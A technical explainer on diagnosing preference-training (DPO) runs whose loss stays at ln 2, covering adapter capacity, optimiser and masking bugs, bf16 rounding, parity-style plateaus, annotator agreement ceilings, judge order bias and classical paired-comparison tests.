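W′ = W + (α/r) × BA,

where B and A are two thin matrices, r is the rank and α is a fixed scaling factor. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, while a rank-16 adapter for it has 131,072, or 0.8 per cent as many. B starts at zero, so the adapter initially changes nothing and DPO still starts at ln 2.

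A low-rank adapter limits the kinds of change that training can make, but it has plenty of capacity to fit preference labels. Thinking Machines calculate that a rank-1 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters. In their reinforcement learning experiments, where each attempt, like a preference label, provides about one bit of feedback, rank 1 matched full fine-tuning. They didn't test DPO, but by the same count, tens of thousands of preference labels should fit easily.

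Direct evidence from DPO mostly suggests that training a small number of parameters is enough. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) trained four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters at ranks 16 and 64, with three random seeds, and got roughly the same results at both ranks. Its preference pairs had large score gaps, so subtler preferences might need a higher rank. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trained only one added layer at the bottom of the network. On Llama 3.1 8B, this gave a length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 20.5 per cent, compared with 20.2 for full DPO, though it did slightly worse on another benchmark.

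Some experiments do favour full fine-tuning. Feng and Yang's GPT-2 model reached 90.1 per cent accuracy with a simplified form of DPO that had no reference model, and 88.5 per cent with a rank-8 adapter. Their supervised runs suggest that rank wasn't the main limit. The table compares those runs after three epochs with *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026), which trained a text-embedding model with the Bradley-Terry loss on only 750 examples:

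| Adapter rank | GPT-2, 283,000 examples | Embedding model, 750 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 85.7% | 67.6% |
| 8 | 86.3% | 68.3% |
| 16 | 85.2% | 68.7% |
| 32 | – | 67.1% |
| 64 | – | 63.8% |
| Full fine-tuning | 89.2% | – |

Raising GPT-2's LoRA rank from 4 to 16 didn't narrow the gap to full fine-tuning, which suggests that rank wasn't the limit. In the embedding model, the highest rank did worst, probably because it had too many parameters for the few examples, although each figure comes from a single seed. A higher nominal rank may also go unused. *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* notes that LoRA's updates often involve far fewer directions than the rank allows, and that its usual scaling can make higher ranks do worse.

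*Judging the Judges* (2026) reports the clearest case of an adapter hiding a difference in the training signal. In reinforcement learning, full fine-tuning gave test scores of 0.296, 0.317 and 0.330 with three different reward sources, but a rank-32 adapter scored 0.295 with each of them. The paper attributes this to the adapter's limited capacity. A poorly chosen learning rate could have the same effect, since Thinking Machines found that LoRA needs a rate about ten times as high as full fine-tuning.

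The choice of layers can matter more than rank. In Thinking Machines' supervised experiments, adapters on the attention layers alone did worse than adapters on the feed-forward layers, even with about the same number of parameters.

If the loss has never left ln 2, the LoRA rank is probably not the cause, and raising it from 8 to 256 is unlikely to help. In theory, the expected first update is the same at every rank if α is fixed, and Thinking Machines found that learning curves at different ranks were almost identical early in training. Low-rank runs fell behind only later, when their adapters ran out of capacity.

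### Testing whether capacity is the cause

The basic test is to train models of different sizes on the same pairs, in the same order and with the same recipe, and compare them on the same held-out pairs. The models should come from one family, such as Qwen2.5, so that their pretraining is as similar as possible. If the smaller model does worse, it should be retrained with a few other learning rates, because the best rate may depend on size.

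| Held-out result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Small model at chance, large one clearly above | The pairs contain a signal that the small model couldn't use |
| Every size at chance | Probably the labels or the training setup, though all the models may lack the same feature |
| Adapter at chance, full fine-tuning clearly above | The adapter's layers, learning rate or rank |
| Scoring head at chance, full fine-tuning clearly above | The features need to change, not just their weights in the score |

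If a larger model succeeds, the labels aren't pure noise. The smaller model may still be able to represent the preference, because larger networks can be easier to train and gradient descent sometimes stalls on tasks that a network could in principle perform.

Using the same held-out pairs for both models also makes the comparison more precise. If exactly one model is right on a share s of n independent pairs, the standard error of a small difference in accuracy is about √(s/n). With 5,000 pairs and s = 30 per cent, the standard error is 0.8 percentage points, compared with 1.0 if each model had its own set of 5,000 pairs.

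Uncertain labels can still make a null result hard to interpret. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) avoids much of this problem by using a fixed 70-billion-parameter reward model to label the data for models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. These labels follow a rule that a larger network can represent, so if a small model fails on them, annotator error can't be the reason.

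## Optimiser and implementation failures

When models of every size stay at chance on the same pairs, the training setup may be at fault rather than the labels. Most such faults leave a trace in the log or in the weights:

| Fault | Margins | Gradient norm | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model shares the trained model's weights | Zero at every step | Usually normal | Change |
| Frozen or disconnected adapter | Zero | Zero, or normal if the optimiser holds the wrong weights | Unchanged |
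| Mask counts only prompt tokens | Zero | Zero | Unchanged |
| Truncation removes every response | Zero | Zero | Unchanged |
| Chosen and rejected columns mixed at random | Spread around zero | Normal | Change |
| Learning rate too low or warm-up too long | Tiny | Normal | Change slightly |
| Low-precision rounding | Tiny | Normal | Mostly identical to the start |

### Margins that stay at zero

The reference model has to stay frozen while the trained model changes. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* reproduces DPO code that subtracts the reference model's log-probability difference from the trained model's. If both model variables point to the same weights, the two differences are always equal and the loss is 0.6931 at every step.

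The model may still be changing. Training code normally runs the reference without tracking gradients, so each pair still produces a gradient of β/2 times the usual difference between the chosen and rejected log-probability gradients. In a normal run, the weight on a pair shrinks as its margin grows, but here it stays at one half and nothing holds the model near its starting point. The run looks stalled because the logged rewards stay at zero, but the logged log-probabilities move as the model drifts, which reveals the fault.

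Computing the reference model's log-probabilities once, before training, prevents this because later changes to the weights can't alter the stored values. Lambert suggests precomputing them to save memory.

Some setups deliberately share weights between the trained model and the reference. In Tunix's *DPO Demo with math (gsm8k)*, an example from a Google training library, the trained model is a LoRA adapter on top of the reference model's weights. This works only if the code switches the adapter off when it scores the reference. TRL, Hugging Face's training library, has an option that moves the reference towards the trained model every 512 steps, by default 60 per cent of the way. When the two models differ only slightly, each move cuts the margins to about 40 per cent of their previous size. A margin of 0.5 would fall to 0.2, and the loss would rise from 0.474 to 0.598.

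An adapter won't train if its weights are frozen, and Hugging Face's adapter library loads existing adapters frozen unless `is_trainable=True` is set. It also won't train if the script creates the optimiser before adding the adapter, because the optimiser never receives the adapter's weights. A third cause is starting both of the adapter's matrices, A and B, at zero. Each matrix's gradient contains the other matrix as a factor, so both gradients stay at zero. Standard LoRA avoids this by setting only B to zero.

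The gradient can also fail to reach the weights when a separate program computes the scores. *pretrained model weights not updating during dpo training*, a question on a programming forum, describes a run on ProteinMPNN, a model that designs protein sequences. The weights never changed, and the trained and reference models always gave the same scores, even at very high learning rates. The user had checked that the weights were trainable, but a separate script did the scoring. If that script returned its scores as plain numbers, the training code could not backpropagate from them to the weights, which would explain the symptoms.

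A simple check is to copy the trainable weights, train briefly and compare the new weights with the copy. Hugging Face's *test dpo trainer* does this with a learning rate of 0.9, which is 900,000 times TRL's default. The test can therefore catch a disconnected weight but not a learning rate that is too low.

### Masks and truncation

A mask tells the trainer which tokens to count in a response's log-probability. If the mask is inverted and counts only the prompt, both responses get the same sum and the margin is always zero. The logged log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses are then identical, which almost never happens otherwise.

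Including the prompt in the log-probability sums is harmless under the standard loss, because the prompt's terms cancel. Leaving out the first token of each response can cause problems when responses are short. In the earlier example, "blue" and "green" differ only in that token.

Truncation can remove the responses altogether. By default, TRL limits the prompt and response together to 1,024 tokens and keeps the start. A prompt of 1,024 tokens or more leaves no response, so the pair has a margin of zero and no gradient. A prompt of 1,000 tokens leaves 24 tokens of each response, which may be identical if both begin with the same polite opening.

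When only some prompts are too long, the loss can fall while reward accuracy stays below 50 per cent. Suppose that truncation removes both responses from 60 per cent of the pairs and the model reaches a loss of 0.55 on the rest. The average loss is 0.636, which shows that the model is learning. But the trainer counts a zero margin as wrong, so reward accuracy can't exceed 40 per cent. Counting the prompts that exceed the limit takes minutes, and setting `max_length=None` turns truncation off.

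### Mixed and swapped columns

Developers often show a judge the two responses in random order, so that a bias towards whichever comes first doesn't consistently help either response. If the code records the winner as "first" or "second" and then loses track of the order, about half the labels are reversed, and the model can't learn the judge's preferences from them. Gradients and weight changes look normal, and the loss stays at ln 2 or slightly above it until the model starts to memorise the labels.

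If the code swaps the chosen and rejected responses in every training pair, the training loss falls as usual rather than stalling, but the model learns to prefer the worse responses. If the held-out pairs are labelled correctly, their accuracy drops below 50 per cent and their loss rises above ln 2. If the same code swapped the held-out pairs too, the logged metrics all look healthy, and only reading some pairs will reveal the mistake.

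Merging two equally large datasets with opposite column conventions makes the labels cancel if the model can't tell which dataset a pair came from. If the datasets differ in topic or style, the model can learn the right preference on one and the wrong one on the other.

### Learning rates that barely move the weights

Most preference runs use AdamW, which divides each weight's average gradient by the gradient's typical size. Each step is therefore at most about as large as the learning rate, however large the gradient, so no weight can move much further over a run than the sum of the learning rates at each step. With TRL's default learning rate of 0.000001, falling linearly to zero over 600 steps, that limit is about 0.0003.

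A long warm-up can take up the whole run. If the learning rate rises linearly over 1,000 steps but training ends after 300, the rates add up to only 15 per cent of the total without a warm-up. Very large batches have a similar effect because they reduce the number of steps. One pass over 60,000 pairs takes 7,500 steps in batches of 8 but only 117 in batches of 512.

Low rates are normal for DPO, however. Lambert calls them "surprisingly low". Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, repeated the published DPO recipe for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, with a peak rate of 0.0000025 and 2,955 steps. The weights moved by less than 0.1 per cent of their overall size, yet final training accuracy was 68 and 63 per cent in two runs. Tiny weight changes are therefore not a fault in themselves. (A very small β can also make real movement look like a stall in the log.)

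### Steps that bfloat16 rounds away

At such low rates, the number format of the weights matters. Bfloat16 (bf16) uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. The seven fraction bits divide the range between consecutive powers of two into 128 equal gaps. A weight of 0.02 lies between 1/64 and 1/32, where representable values are spaced (1/64)/128, or about 0.000122, apart.

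If the optimiser adds 0.000001 to this weight, the result is less than halfway to the next bf16 number, and rounding to the nearest returns the original weight. The next step starts from the same place and disappears too, so more steps of that size don't help:

| Weight | Gap to the next bf16 number | Smallest step that can change it | Effect of a step of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.0078 | 0.0039 | None |
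| 0.1 | 0.00049 | 0.00024 | None |
| 0.02 | 0.00012 | 0.000061 | None |
| 0.001 | 0.0000076 | 0.0000038 | None |
| 0.0004 | 0.0000019 | 0.00000095 | Moves one gap |

Steps of this size change only weights with magnitudes below about 0.0005. This limit is approximate because AdamW's step size varies. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (Singh, 2026) gives a bound of 7.3 times the learning rate for a single step with PyTorch's default settings, but reports that most steps are much smaller than the learning rate.

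Shiromani measured the effect in DPO. The experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on UltraFeedback for 600 steps, either with the weights in bf16 or with a copy in fp32, the ordinary 32-bit format:

| Learning rate | Weights unchanged, bf16 | Distance moved, bf16 | Distance moved, fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000005 | 99% | 0.0023% | 0.032% |
| 0.000005 | 91% | 0.059% | 0.29% |
| 0.00005 | 37% | 1.7% | 3.0% |

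The distances are percentages of the weights' overall size. TRL's default rate falls between the top two rows.

Shiromani didn't report the DPO loss, but it can be roughly estimated from other measurements of the same runs. At the lowest learning rate, the bf16 model moved 14 times less far, and movement of a given size had about a tenth of the effect on its output, measured by KL divergence. KL divergence grows with the square of the distance moved, so in total it was about 2,000 times smaller. Changes in log-probability scale roughly with the square root of KL divergence, so they would be about 45 times smaller. If margins shrank by the same factor, a run that should have reached a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.474 would end at a margin of 0.011 and a loss of 0.688, which would look like a stall on most charts.

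Even when rounding erases most weight updates, the few that remain are sometimes enough to lower the loss without producing a useful model. Singh trained models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. In one comparison at a low learning rate, rounding erased more than 99 per cent of the updates to the bf16 weights at every check. The loss still fell to 0.25, but the robot succeeded in only 5.1 per cent of attempts. With fp32 weights, the loss fell to 0.19 and the robot succeeded in 80.9 per cent.

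Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) includes a case closer to a complete failure, in which a 600-million-parameter model was trained by reinforcement learning to give the shortest possible answers. With bf16 weights, training failed at a learning rate of 0.000001 and succeeded at 0.00001. Rounding is the likelier cause, because training and text generation both used bf16 in this case. The article attributes its failures to a difference in precision between the two.

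Rounding can also make the logged margin wrong. A long response may have a summed log-probability of −300, and bf16 numbers of that size are 2 apart. If the code stores these sums in bf16, a real change of half a nat can disappear from the margin. The code should therefore keep the sums in fp32, even if the rest of the computation uses lower precision.

### Keeping the small steps

The usual remedy is to keep full-precision master weights. The optimiser updates an fp32 copy of each weight, where small updates accumulate instead of being lost to rounding, and the model rounds that copy to bf16 only for its calculations. For a weight near 0.02, the bf16 value changes after about 61 steps of 0.000001 in the same direction, when the copy passes the halfway point to the next bf16 value.

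Updates that accumulate in an fp32 copy can take many steps to show in the bf16 weights. In *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding*, Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues (2026) kept an fp32 copy while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning at a learning rate of 0.000001. After four steps, 98.8 per cent of the bf16 weights still had their starting values. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) reports that only 0.4 to 0.5 per cent of bf16 weights changed at each step in a similar setting. Even after Shiromani's successful OLMo runs, 48 per cent of the weights matched the starting model once rounded to bf16. A check for frozen weights should therefore compare the fp32 copies.

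Stochastic rounding is an alternative that rounds up or down at random, with the nearer number more likely. A step of 0.000001 covers 1/122 of the gap between adjacent numbers near 0.02, so the weight has a 0.8 per cent chance of moving to the next number. The average movement per step is exactly 0.000001. Over 1,000 steps the weight moves about eight times, give or take three, whereas with ordinary rounding it would not move at all.

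Nazemi and colleagues applied stochastic rounding when converting their fp32 copy to bf16. On models of 1.5, 14 and 30 billion parameters, training then progressed as fast as with fp16, a 16-bit format with smaller gaps between values. Doubling the learning rate also worked, but at high rewards the model drifted about 1.5 times as far from the reference model as with fp16.

Stochastic rounding can also work without an fp32 copy. In a pretraining experiment, *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) found that it made bf16 weights perform nearly as well as fp32 weights. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that it lowered the best learning rate for bf16 weights to the fp32 level. This implies that a rate tuned with fp32 weights can be too low for bf16 weights without stochastic rounding.

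### TRL's defaults

Hugging Face lists these defaults for its DPO trainer in the development documentation that followed version 1.10.0:

| Setting | Default | When it becomes risky |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.000001, no warm-up, linear decay | With bf16 weights or an adapter |
| Weight format | fp32 if the trainer loads the model by name | When the user loads the model first |
| Calculations | bf16 | Safe with fp32 weights |
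| Maximum length | 1,024 tokens, prompt included | With long prompts |
| Truncation | Keeps the start | With long prompts |

Two scripts that look equivalent can store the weights differently. If the user gives the trainer a model's name, the weights load in fp32, but if the user first loads the model with `from_pretrained`, recent versions of Hugging Face's Transformers library use the format in the model's configuration, which is often bf16. An older quick start in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* loads the model this second way. The current page's example of choosing a format also selects bf16, without changing the learning rate. PyTorch's AdamW doesn't keep an fp32 copy of the weights, so following either example can lead to bf16 weights with steps of 0.000001. Some distributed-training tools do keep an fp32 copy, which removes the problem.

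Rounding affects adapters less. LoRA's B matrix starts at zero, where bf16 numbers are very close together, so its weights can grow to about 0.0005 in steps of 0.000001 before rounding stops them. But the default learning rate is low for adapters in any number format. Hugging Face recommends about 0.00001 for them, which is ten times the default.

Checking the format at run time is safer than reading the code. Singh examined 12 open codebases for training robot models and found that nine had a default or documented recipe with bf16 trainable weights and no fp32 copy. One of them accepted a request for fp32 but ignored it. Singh had marked it as safe after reading the code, and found the problem only by building the training setup and listing the formats of its trainable weights.

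### Learnable data that still stalls

Training can be slow even when the code is correct and the labels are clean. Parity functions are the standard example of a simple rule that is hard for gradient descent to learn. Each example has n bits, written as +1 or −1. The label is the product of k of them, and the learner has to find which k. In the earlier example, annotators preferred long answers when the prompt asked for detail and short ones when it asked for brevity. That preference is a parity of two bits.

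Parities are hard to learn because finding part of the rule doesn't improve a learner's accuracy. If the bits are random, someone who knows all but one of the k relevant bits can still only guess the label.

The same problem appears in the gradient. At chance, the gradient for any weight is proportional to the average product of the label and g, where g is the derivative of the model's score with respect to that weight. If g is scaled so that its mean square is 1, the squares of its correlations with all the parity functions add up to at most 1, because different parity functions are uncorrelated.

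With n = 50 and k = 6, there are 15,890,700 possible parities. The average squared correlation is at most one divided by that number, so the correlation with the true rule is typically no more than about 0.00025. In a batch of 64 examples, random variation in the measured correlation is about 1/√64 = 0.125, or 500 times as large. The batch would need about 16 million examples for the signal to match the noise. Yet linear algebra on the bits can recover the rule from little more than 50 clean examples.

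Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah used an argument of this kind in 2017 to prove that gradient-based training fails on parities of many bits. Boaz Barak and colleagues showed in 2022 that several kinds of neural network can learn parities of a few bits, though the loss stays near chance for a long time and then drops abruptly. The networks were making progress during the plateau, because the gradients on the relevant bits differed slightly from the rest and the difference built up.

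A model with two weights shows how steady progress can look like a sudden breakthrough. Suppose the margin on every pair is u × v, as when one layer has to detect a feature and the next has to use it. The gradient for u is proportional to v and the gradient for v to u, so both grow slowly while they are small. Starting from u = v = 0.001, continuous gradient descent gives:

| Time | u and v | Margin | Loss |
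|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.6931 |
| 4.6 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.6931 |
| 9.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.6882 |
| 14.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.3133 |

Both weights grow a hundredfold in the first 9.2 units of time, but the loss falls by only 0.005. Starting the weights ten times smaller would lengthen the plateau by 4.6 units. If both matrices of an adapter start at zero, the plateau never ends.

### Parity in preference training

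The gradient argument also applies to preference pairs. Suppose a response's true quality is a parity of its features, and annotators always choose a response with quality +1 over one with −1. At zero margin, the expected gradient depends on the average of g over the good responses minus its average over the bad ones. That difference is twice the average of quality times g, which is the same tiny correlation as before. A reward model or DPO run that started without useful features would face the same plateau.

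So far, only an analogy suggests that this happens in real preference training. WorldPM's sudden drop isn't an example, because that run was never at chance. Language models start with features learned from text, and a rule that is a parity of raw bits may correspond to a single feature the model already has. Real preferences also tend to correlate with simple properties such as length, which would lower the loss at least a little from the start. A run would stay at ln 2 only if the dataset's labels were unrelated to every such property. Pairs of calculations with planted sign errors might come close if two errors cancel, because the answer is then right whenever the number of errors is even.

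A parity plateau would look the same in the training log as randomly mixed columns, with normal gradients, changing weights and a flat loss. Testing whether the model can memorise a small set of pairs wouldn't distinguish them either, because a large model can memorise both. Much longer training or far larger batches could end the plateau but wouldn't help with random labels. A quicker check is to train on an easier version of the rule, with fewer relevant features, and see whether the loss falls.

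## Measuring the learnable signal from the data alone

You can distinguish a hard-to-learn rule from random labels by having a second annotator label the same pairs, but not from the training log alone. Two annotators who follow the same rule will usually agree, however hard the rule is for gradient descent to find, while two who are guessing will agree half the time. Relabelling a few hundred pairs often costs less than another training run, and the agreement rate also gives a limit on how accurate any model could be.

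### The agreement ceiling

Suppose that a share p of annotators would choose the more popular response in a pair. No model can expect to predict a new annotator's choice correctly more often than p. Two independent annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Write s = 2p − 1, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous one. Then, for that pair,

best accuracy = (1 + s)/2 and agreement = (1 + s²)/2.

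Now average over all pairs. If the overall agreement rate is a, the average of s² is 2a − 1. Because s lies between 0 and 1, it is never smaller than s², so its average is at least 2a − 1. Its average is also at most √(2a − 1), because the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares. Therefore

a ≤ best possible accuracy ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1))/2.

With a = 0.73, the ceiling is between 73 and 84 per cent. It is 73 per cent if annotators are unanimous on 46 per cent of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, and 84 per cent if every pair splits 84 to 16. The same two extremes give the range for the lowest possible loss:

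| Agreement a | Best accuracy, unanimous pairs and coin flips | Best accuracy, all pairs split equally | Best loss in the two cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.693 and 0.693 |
| 52% | 52% | 60% | 0.665 and 0.673 |
| 60% | 60% | 72% | 0.555 and 0.589 |
| 73% | 73% | 84% | 0.374 and 0.441 |
| 90% | 90% | 95% | 0.139 and 0.207 |

If annotators agree 73 per cent of the time, their disagreements can't explain a loss of 0.693. If they agree only 50 per cent of the time (a = 0.5), they split evenly on every pair, and there is nothing to learn from the pair alone.

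Establishing that a is 0.5 takes a large sample, because agreement depends on the square of s and weak preferences barely affect it. Splits of 60 to 40 raise agreement only to 52 per cent. An agreement rate of 50 per cent measured on 500 pairs is compatible with a true rate of 54.4 per cent, which would put the ceiling as high as 65 per cent.

Researchers sometimes treat the rate at which annotators agree as the upper limit on a model's accuracy. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports that three experts labelled each of 5,651 pairs of research reports and agreed 71.4 per cent of the time. The paper calls this a practical upper bound and concludes that its model, at 65.7 per cent, has closed most of the gap. But the ceiling could be anywhere from 71.4 to 83 per cent, or as high as 92 per cent if the test labels are majority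 votes of three experts, so the model may have much more left to learn than the paper suggests.

A third label per pair doesn't narrow the range, because the chance that three annotators agree also depends only on s². A fourth label helps. With a = 0.73, all four annotators would agree on 53 per cent of pairs in the first case and 50 per cent in the second, and detecting that gap takes a couple of thousand pairs.

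### What the ceiling assumes

The formula assumes that each label is a choice between two responses, that annotators work independently, and that the pairs with second labels are typical of the dataset. The model must also see the same information as the annotators and be tested on labels from the same population. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026), which studies emotion labels, estimates the ceiling from half of the annotators and scores the model on the other half, so that the same random errors don't affect both. With this split, a model that clearly beats the ceiling suggests that test labels have leaked or that an assumption has failed.

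Shared bias raises the agreement rate without adding anything the developer wants the model to learn. If all annotators prefer longer answers, they will often agree, and a model can match their labels by learning to pick the longer answer. The ceiling is still correct for predicting the labels, but not for judging quality.

The ceiling estimated from agreement can be wrong even for the labels if the bias depends on something the model doesn't see. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), two small models chose the second response about 80 per cent of the time when asked which one had more of some quality, such as clarity. Two judges that chose at random with this bias, regardless of content, would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of pairs shown in the same order. The formula would put the ceiling at 68 to 80 per cent, but a reward model couldn't beat 50 per cent because it doesn't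 know the order. Shuffling the order separately for each annotator removes this kind of agreement.

Excluding ties also makes agreement look higher. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), annotators compared 120 pairs of answers and could call a tie. In 63 per cent of disagreements, one annotator called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, their average Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.68, or about 84 per cent agreement if each side wins equally often. The researchers also left out one of the six annotators for agreeing less with the others, which raises the figure further.

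### Comparing annotators with themselves

An agreement rate of 50 per cent can result from strong preferences that cancel out. In the earlier example of two opposed groups, each annotator agrees with their own previous label 82 per cent of the time. Putting 0.82 into the formula gives an accuracy ceiling of 82 to 90 per cent for a model that is given the annotator's identity.

However, high self-agreement doesn't prove that annotators' tastes differ. They may each be consistent but interpret the instructions differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Clearer instructions would fix this disagreement, but not one caused by a real difference in taste.

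Asking judges about separate qualities can help show where they disagree. Cao and colleagues had 21 language models compare responses on 87 attributes as well as overall. Even when two models chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9 per cent of the attribute comparisons (leaving out the two small models with the strong order bias). Seven people showed a similar pattern on 23 cases, with 62.1 per cent agreement on the overall choice and 92.3 per cent on attributes. This suggests that judges often disagree about which qualities matter most, rather than choosing at random. But the models' attribute figure includes only answers that stayed the same when the order of the responses was reversed. Their overall choices were not filtered this way, so the gap is probably smaller than it looks.

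### Current agreement rates

Human agreement on ordinary preference pairs is often 70 to 76 per cent. Shen and colleagues quote earlier figures of 76 per cent for summaries and 73 per cent for general instructions, close to the 71.4 per cent for research reports. The 21 models in Cao and colleagues' study agreed with one another on 74.0 per cent of 50,013 pairs. However, the researchers had first screened the pairs using one model's order-stable judgments, which may have removed some of the hardest pairs.

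Self-agreement in the repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* was 68.0 per cent over all 75 comparisons, with a margin of error of about 11 points. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that the 2026 language models it tested were much more consistent, repeating 91 to 98 per cent of their verdicts.

| Labels compared | Agreement | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Different people, summaries | 76% | 76–86% |
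| Different people, general instructions | 73% | 73–84% |
| Different experts, research reports | 71.4% | 71–83% |
| Different language models | 74.0% | 74–85% |
| The same person after three days | 68.0% | 68–80%, if the model knows the person |
| The same language model | 91–98% | Between 91% and 99% |

When one language model labels a whole dataset, the last row applies, and random error is unlikely to cause a stall. But a model that gives the same verdicts each time may be repeating a bias or a preference cycle, like the fixed cycle Pokharel and colleagues describe. Its labels may also differ from people's. Cao and colleagues' models matched the reference labels, which came mostly from people, on between 47.9 and 72.7 per cent of 11,765 pairs.

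### Order bias in AI labels

A language model judging a pair of responses sometimes chooses one because of its position. The usual test is to show the model each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models compared 1,200 pairs this way and had to pick a winner. Reversing the order changed the winner in 24 per cent of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and in 53 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1.

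Other studies report much less bias, partly because they measure something different. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures how far the first response's share of wins is from 50 per cent. The gap was 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B. This measure misses reversals that cancel out. A judge that picks whichever response comes first in 12 per cent of pairs, and whichever comes second in another 12 per cent, would have a gap of zero, although 24 per cent of its verdicts depend on order. Qwen 3 8B's gap of 19.2 points means that at least 38 per cent of its verdicts depend on order.

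Position bias also depends on the judge. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found none in any of the language models it tested from 2026. In *BayesJudge* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost none, but Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the response shown second. Of the 908 comparisons in which its verdict depended on order, it chose whichever response came second in 794 and whichever came first in only one. Developers therefore need to test their chosen judge on their own kind of data.

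If the developer shows each pair once in random order, the trained model can't predict order-dependent verdicts better than chance. When a share f of verdicts depends on order and the rest are predictable, the model's accuracy can reach at most 1 − f/2, which is 88 per cent for f = 0.24 and 73.5 per cent for f = 0.53. Even in the second case the loss could fall to 0.578, or lower if the model can tell which pairs are affected, so order bias of this size can't stall a run by itself. If one system's responses always come first, a bias towards the first position becomes a preference for that system, which the model can learn.

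### Two classical tests

When the same items appear in many comparisons, statistical tests can look for a signal without training a network. Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper tests whether all items have equal merit, using a likelihood ratio. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, gives the formula, which for N comparisons is equivalent to

2N × (ln 2 − average loss with the best-fitting scores).

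If all items are equally good, the statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are items. Bradley applies it to a taste test with four versions of a product and 372 comparisons. The best-fitting scores give an average loss of 0.555, so the statistic is 103, far above the 5 per cent threshold of 7.8. A loss of 0.682 would have reached that threshold.

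The test is useless if every response has its own score and appears in only one comparison, because the fitted loss is then zero whatever the labels are. As when looking for cycles, a developer can instead assign scores to types of response or to the systems that wrote them.

Kendall's coefficient of agreement, u, measures whether judges make the same choices. Each of k judges compares every pair of n items once. If a is the share of agreements among all pairs of judges, averaged over the item pairs, then

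u = 2a − 1.

The coefficient is therefore the quantity under the square root in the agreement ceiling. It is 1 when all judges agree and close to 0 when they choose at random. R Documentation's *Kendall's Coefficient of Agreement* gives the lowest possible value with k judges as −1/(k − 1) if k is even and −1/k if k is odd. The test for whether agreement exceeds chance multiplies u(k − 1) + 1 by the number of item pairs and compares the result with a chi-square distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of pairs.

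Real Statistics' *Kendall's coefficient of agreement u for paired comparisons* works through an example in which eight food critics compare the importance of five features of a restaurant. Their u is 0.243, which corresponds to 62 per cent agreement. This agreement is modest but unlikely to be due to chance (test statistic 27.0, 10 degrees of freedom, p = 0.003).

The two tests give opposite answers for a balanced cycle. In this table, 100 annotators each compare all three pairs of responses:

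| Pattern | Equal-merit statistic (5% threshold 6.0) | Kendall's u | Bradley-Terry fit statistic (5% threshold 3.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B 90–10, B beats C 90–10, A beats C 99–1 | 275 | 0.74 | About 0 |
| A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, all 90–10 | 0 | 0.64 | 221 |
| All pairs 50–50 | 0 | −0.01 | 0 |

The best-fitting scores for a balanced cycle give a loss of exactly ln 2, so the equal-merit statistic is zero. Kendall's u counts agreements on each pair instead of using scores, and here its test statistic is 192 against a threshold of 7.8. *The Effects of Object Shape, Fidelity, Color, and Luminance on Depth Perception* (2020), a study of augmented reality, similarly notes that participants could agree closely even on circular choices.

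The last column comes from another test in Bradley's chapter, which compares the Bradley-Terry model with one that gives every pair its own probability. A developer who finds a high u and an equal-merit statistic near zero can use this test to confirm that the preferences don't fit a single ranking.

These tests on pooled labels cannot distinguish opposed groups from coin flips, since both produce the last row, but testing the groups separately can. In Bradley's example, two judges compared pork from pigs on three diets. The first judge preferred the first diet in only one of its ten comparisons, while the second preferred it in seven of ten. The pooled equal-merit statistic was 1.07, well below the threshold of 6.0, but the statistic for disagreement between the judges was 8.50, above the same threshold. Using separate scores for each judge lowered the average loss from 0.675 to 0.534. These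 figures are rough because each judge made only 15 comparisons.

### Cheap predictors

Agreement limits what a model could learn, but it doesn't show that the signal is easy to find. Testing simple predictors on prompts they haven't seen can give evidence that it is, in minutes.

The simplest baseline always picks the longer response. If it is right 60 per cent of the time on a few thousand pairs, the labels are not random, and a run that stays at chance has missed an easy signal. An accuracy of 40 per cent is just as informative, because picking the shorter response would then be right 60 per cent of the time. An accuracy of 50 per cent is ambiguous, because mixing datasets with opposite length preferences could hide the effect of length in both. Cao and colleagues found that longer responses tended to win in the Nectar dataset but lose in PPE Best-of-K.

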